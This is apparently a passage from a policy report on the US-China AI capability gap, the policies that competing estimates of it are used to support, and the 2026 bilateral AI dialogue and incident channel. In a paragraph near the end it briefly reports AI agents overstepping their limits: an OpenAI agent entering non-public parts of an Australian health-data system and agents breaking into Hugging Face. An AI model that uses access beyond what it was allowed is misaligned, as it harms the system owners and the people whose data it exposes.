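Chinese officials talked more about risks and governance than about the size of the gap. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI making it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons, ABC News reports. The gap in hacking is much wider than in many other fields, so a Chinese security official could want limits on AI even if Chinese models were close behind overall. He could equally want China to catch up faster. Top Chinese leaders have called for both faster development and control of the risks.

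State media did report figures. In October, China Daily led with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of a 3 per cent gap, but it also quoted three Chinese experts whose views were more mixed. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch AI's estimates are far from both figures. They show a lag of no more than 14 months at any point since 2023, and of nearly seven months on 1 September. If Zhang overstated the earlier lag and understated the current one, he exaggerated how quickly China caught up.

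Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. He also said China lagged in original innovation. China has built a lot of computing capacity, he said, but its chips use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in areas including high-end chips and the basic architecture of AI models.

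Chinese developers have often been more cautious than Zhang. Moonshot conceded K3 trailed two American models, Tencent said Hy4 was far behind the best closed models, and DeepSeek reportedly put the gap at three to six months in an internal estimate. A company that publishes a model's weights has good reason not to overclaim, since anyone can test the model. Alibaba was bolder and said Qwen3.8-Max was second only to Claude Fable 5.

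Some Chinese commentators argue for cooperation without mentioning a capability gap. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), published after Xi's visit to Washington, describes China and the United States as the two most influential economies in AI, with complementary strengths. It argues that technology and trade barriers raise costs and slow development in both countries.

### One gap, several policies

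A narrow gap can support at least four policies, each of which needs a further assumption:

| Policy | Argument from a narrow gap | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Chips are the main American advantage left, so the US should protect it | Controls slow Chinese developers more than they speed up China's own chip industry |
| Looser chip controls | China caught up despite the controls, so they have failed | The gap would be about as narrow without them |
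| Faster US development | The US has no time to spare | Caution would cost more time than the lead provides |
| Talks with China | Neither country can impose limits on AI alone | Each side can check that the other keeps its promises |

Commentators made both of the chip arguments in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. In 2026, GLM-5.2 gave critics of the controls a stronger example. The Next Web says Z.ai reportedly trained it on about 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B processors, with no American chips at any stage. If so, the controls didn't stop a Chinese company from training a model about six months behind the frontier, but they might still have made the model later, smaller or more expensive. All measurements of the gap since 2022 were made with controls in place, so we can't use them to determine how narrow the gap would be without controls.

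Sacks is the clearest example for the third policy. For the fourth, commentators usually appeal to the two countries' status as AI powers instead of citing a number. The state broadcaster CCTV's programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) says observers generally believe dialogue and rivalry between the two AI powers will decide humanity's fate in the digital age. That argument depends on China being a strong competitor, but it holds about equally well whether China is two months behind or eight.

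A wide gap can also support different policies. Supporters of chip controls could cite it as proof that the controls work, while supporters of a pause could say that the United States has time to be careful.

### The September dialogue

The two governments announced an AI dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same.

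| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Other agreement | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

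Neither passage limits models, chips or training. They differ most obviously in what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Xinhua, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The ministry kept using the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

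Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary didn't list those areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

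As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating, but more than a month later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said only that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore such a mechanism.

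Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account also has Trump calling for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good, but that they hadn't discussed how to define them, according to a Hong Kong report (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

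Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The two countries' leaders had already affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover much more, but VOA notes that it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks.

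The exchange promised for November was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the meeting took place that day or what came of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did the gap bring about the talks?

The timing gives little support to the idea that a narrowing gap led the two governments to hold talks. If it had, we would expect talks to start or speed up after Chinese models improved. The table lists the main steps beside estimates from about the same time.

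| Date | Step | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | Up to 14 months on Epoch AI's index |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold AI talks | About 6 months on the same index |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel announced | Nearly 7 months on the same index; 3 per cent on LiveBench |
| November 2026 | Reported understanding on military AI | 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index |

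The governments first talked when the gap was close to its widest since 2023. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or Moonshot released K3, so surprise over those models can't have started the process. It could have helped turn a general agreement into an incident channel by September. Four events are too few to rule that out, and the governments could also have anticipated the improvement in Chinese models.

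The summer's AI incidents better explain why the governments agreed on an incident channel in particular, though they may only have made it more urgent. Rudd dates the agreement in principle on the channel to May, and if he is right, the incidents didn't give the governments the idea. CCTV's programme places the agreement alongside several of the incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-data system, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNN reported on 19 September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an AI-assisted report wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material.

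Trade has strongly influenced the form of the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York on 20 September for economic consultations, where their teams also discussed AI. The Commerce Ministry later called this the first AI dialogue within the trade-consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and new trade and investment boards. According to United Daily News, officials were preparing the November exchange through the same mechanism.

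Beijing also had economic reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls. A trade truce was also due to expire on 10 January 2027. Cooperating on AI safety would be a way to improve relations without giving up much, particularly while it involved no binding limits.

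The timing of summits also mattered. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and each new step on AI in 2026 came out of one of those meetings. Leaders usually want something to announce at a summit, which favours dialogues and channels that officials can agree on quickly. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. On 16 November, two days before he landed in Shenzhen, he told reporters that you wouldn't want to insult China just before you got there. But the Commerce Department announced a new restriction, its rule on rented chips, that same day. China threatened countermeasures, but its account of the Shenzhen meeting left chips out.

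Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is only weak evidence, because a negotiator who felt pressured by a rival's progress would have good reason not to admit it. The American position on binding limits is more informative. Sacks opposed slowing down in July, when the lead seemed to have almost disappeared. Trump opposed global regulation in November, when American models were well ahead on Artificial Analysis's index. If estimates of the gap had driven that position, it should have changed at least a little between the two dates. Neither government has published internal records from before the May summit, which could show whether either discussed the gap when it decided to talk.
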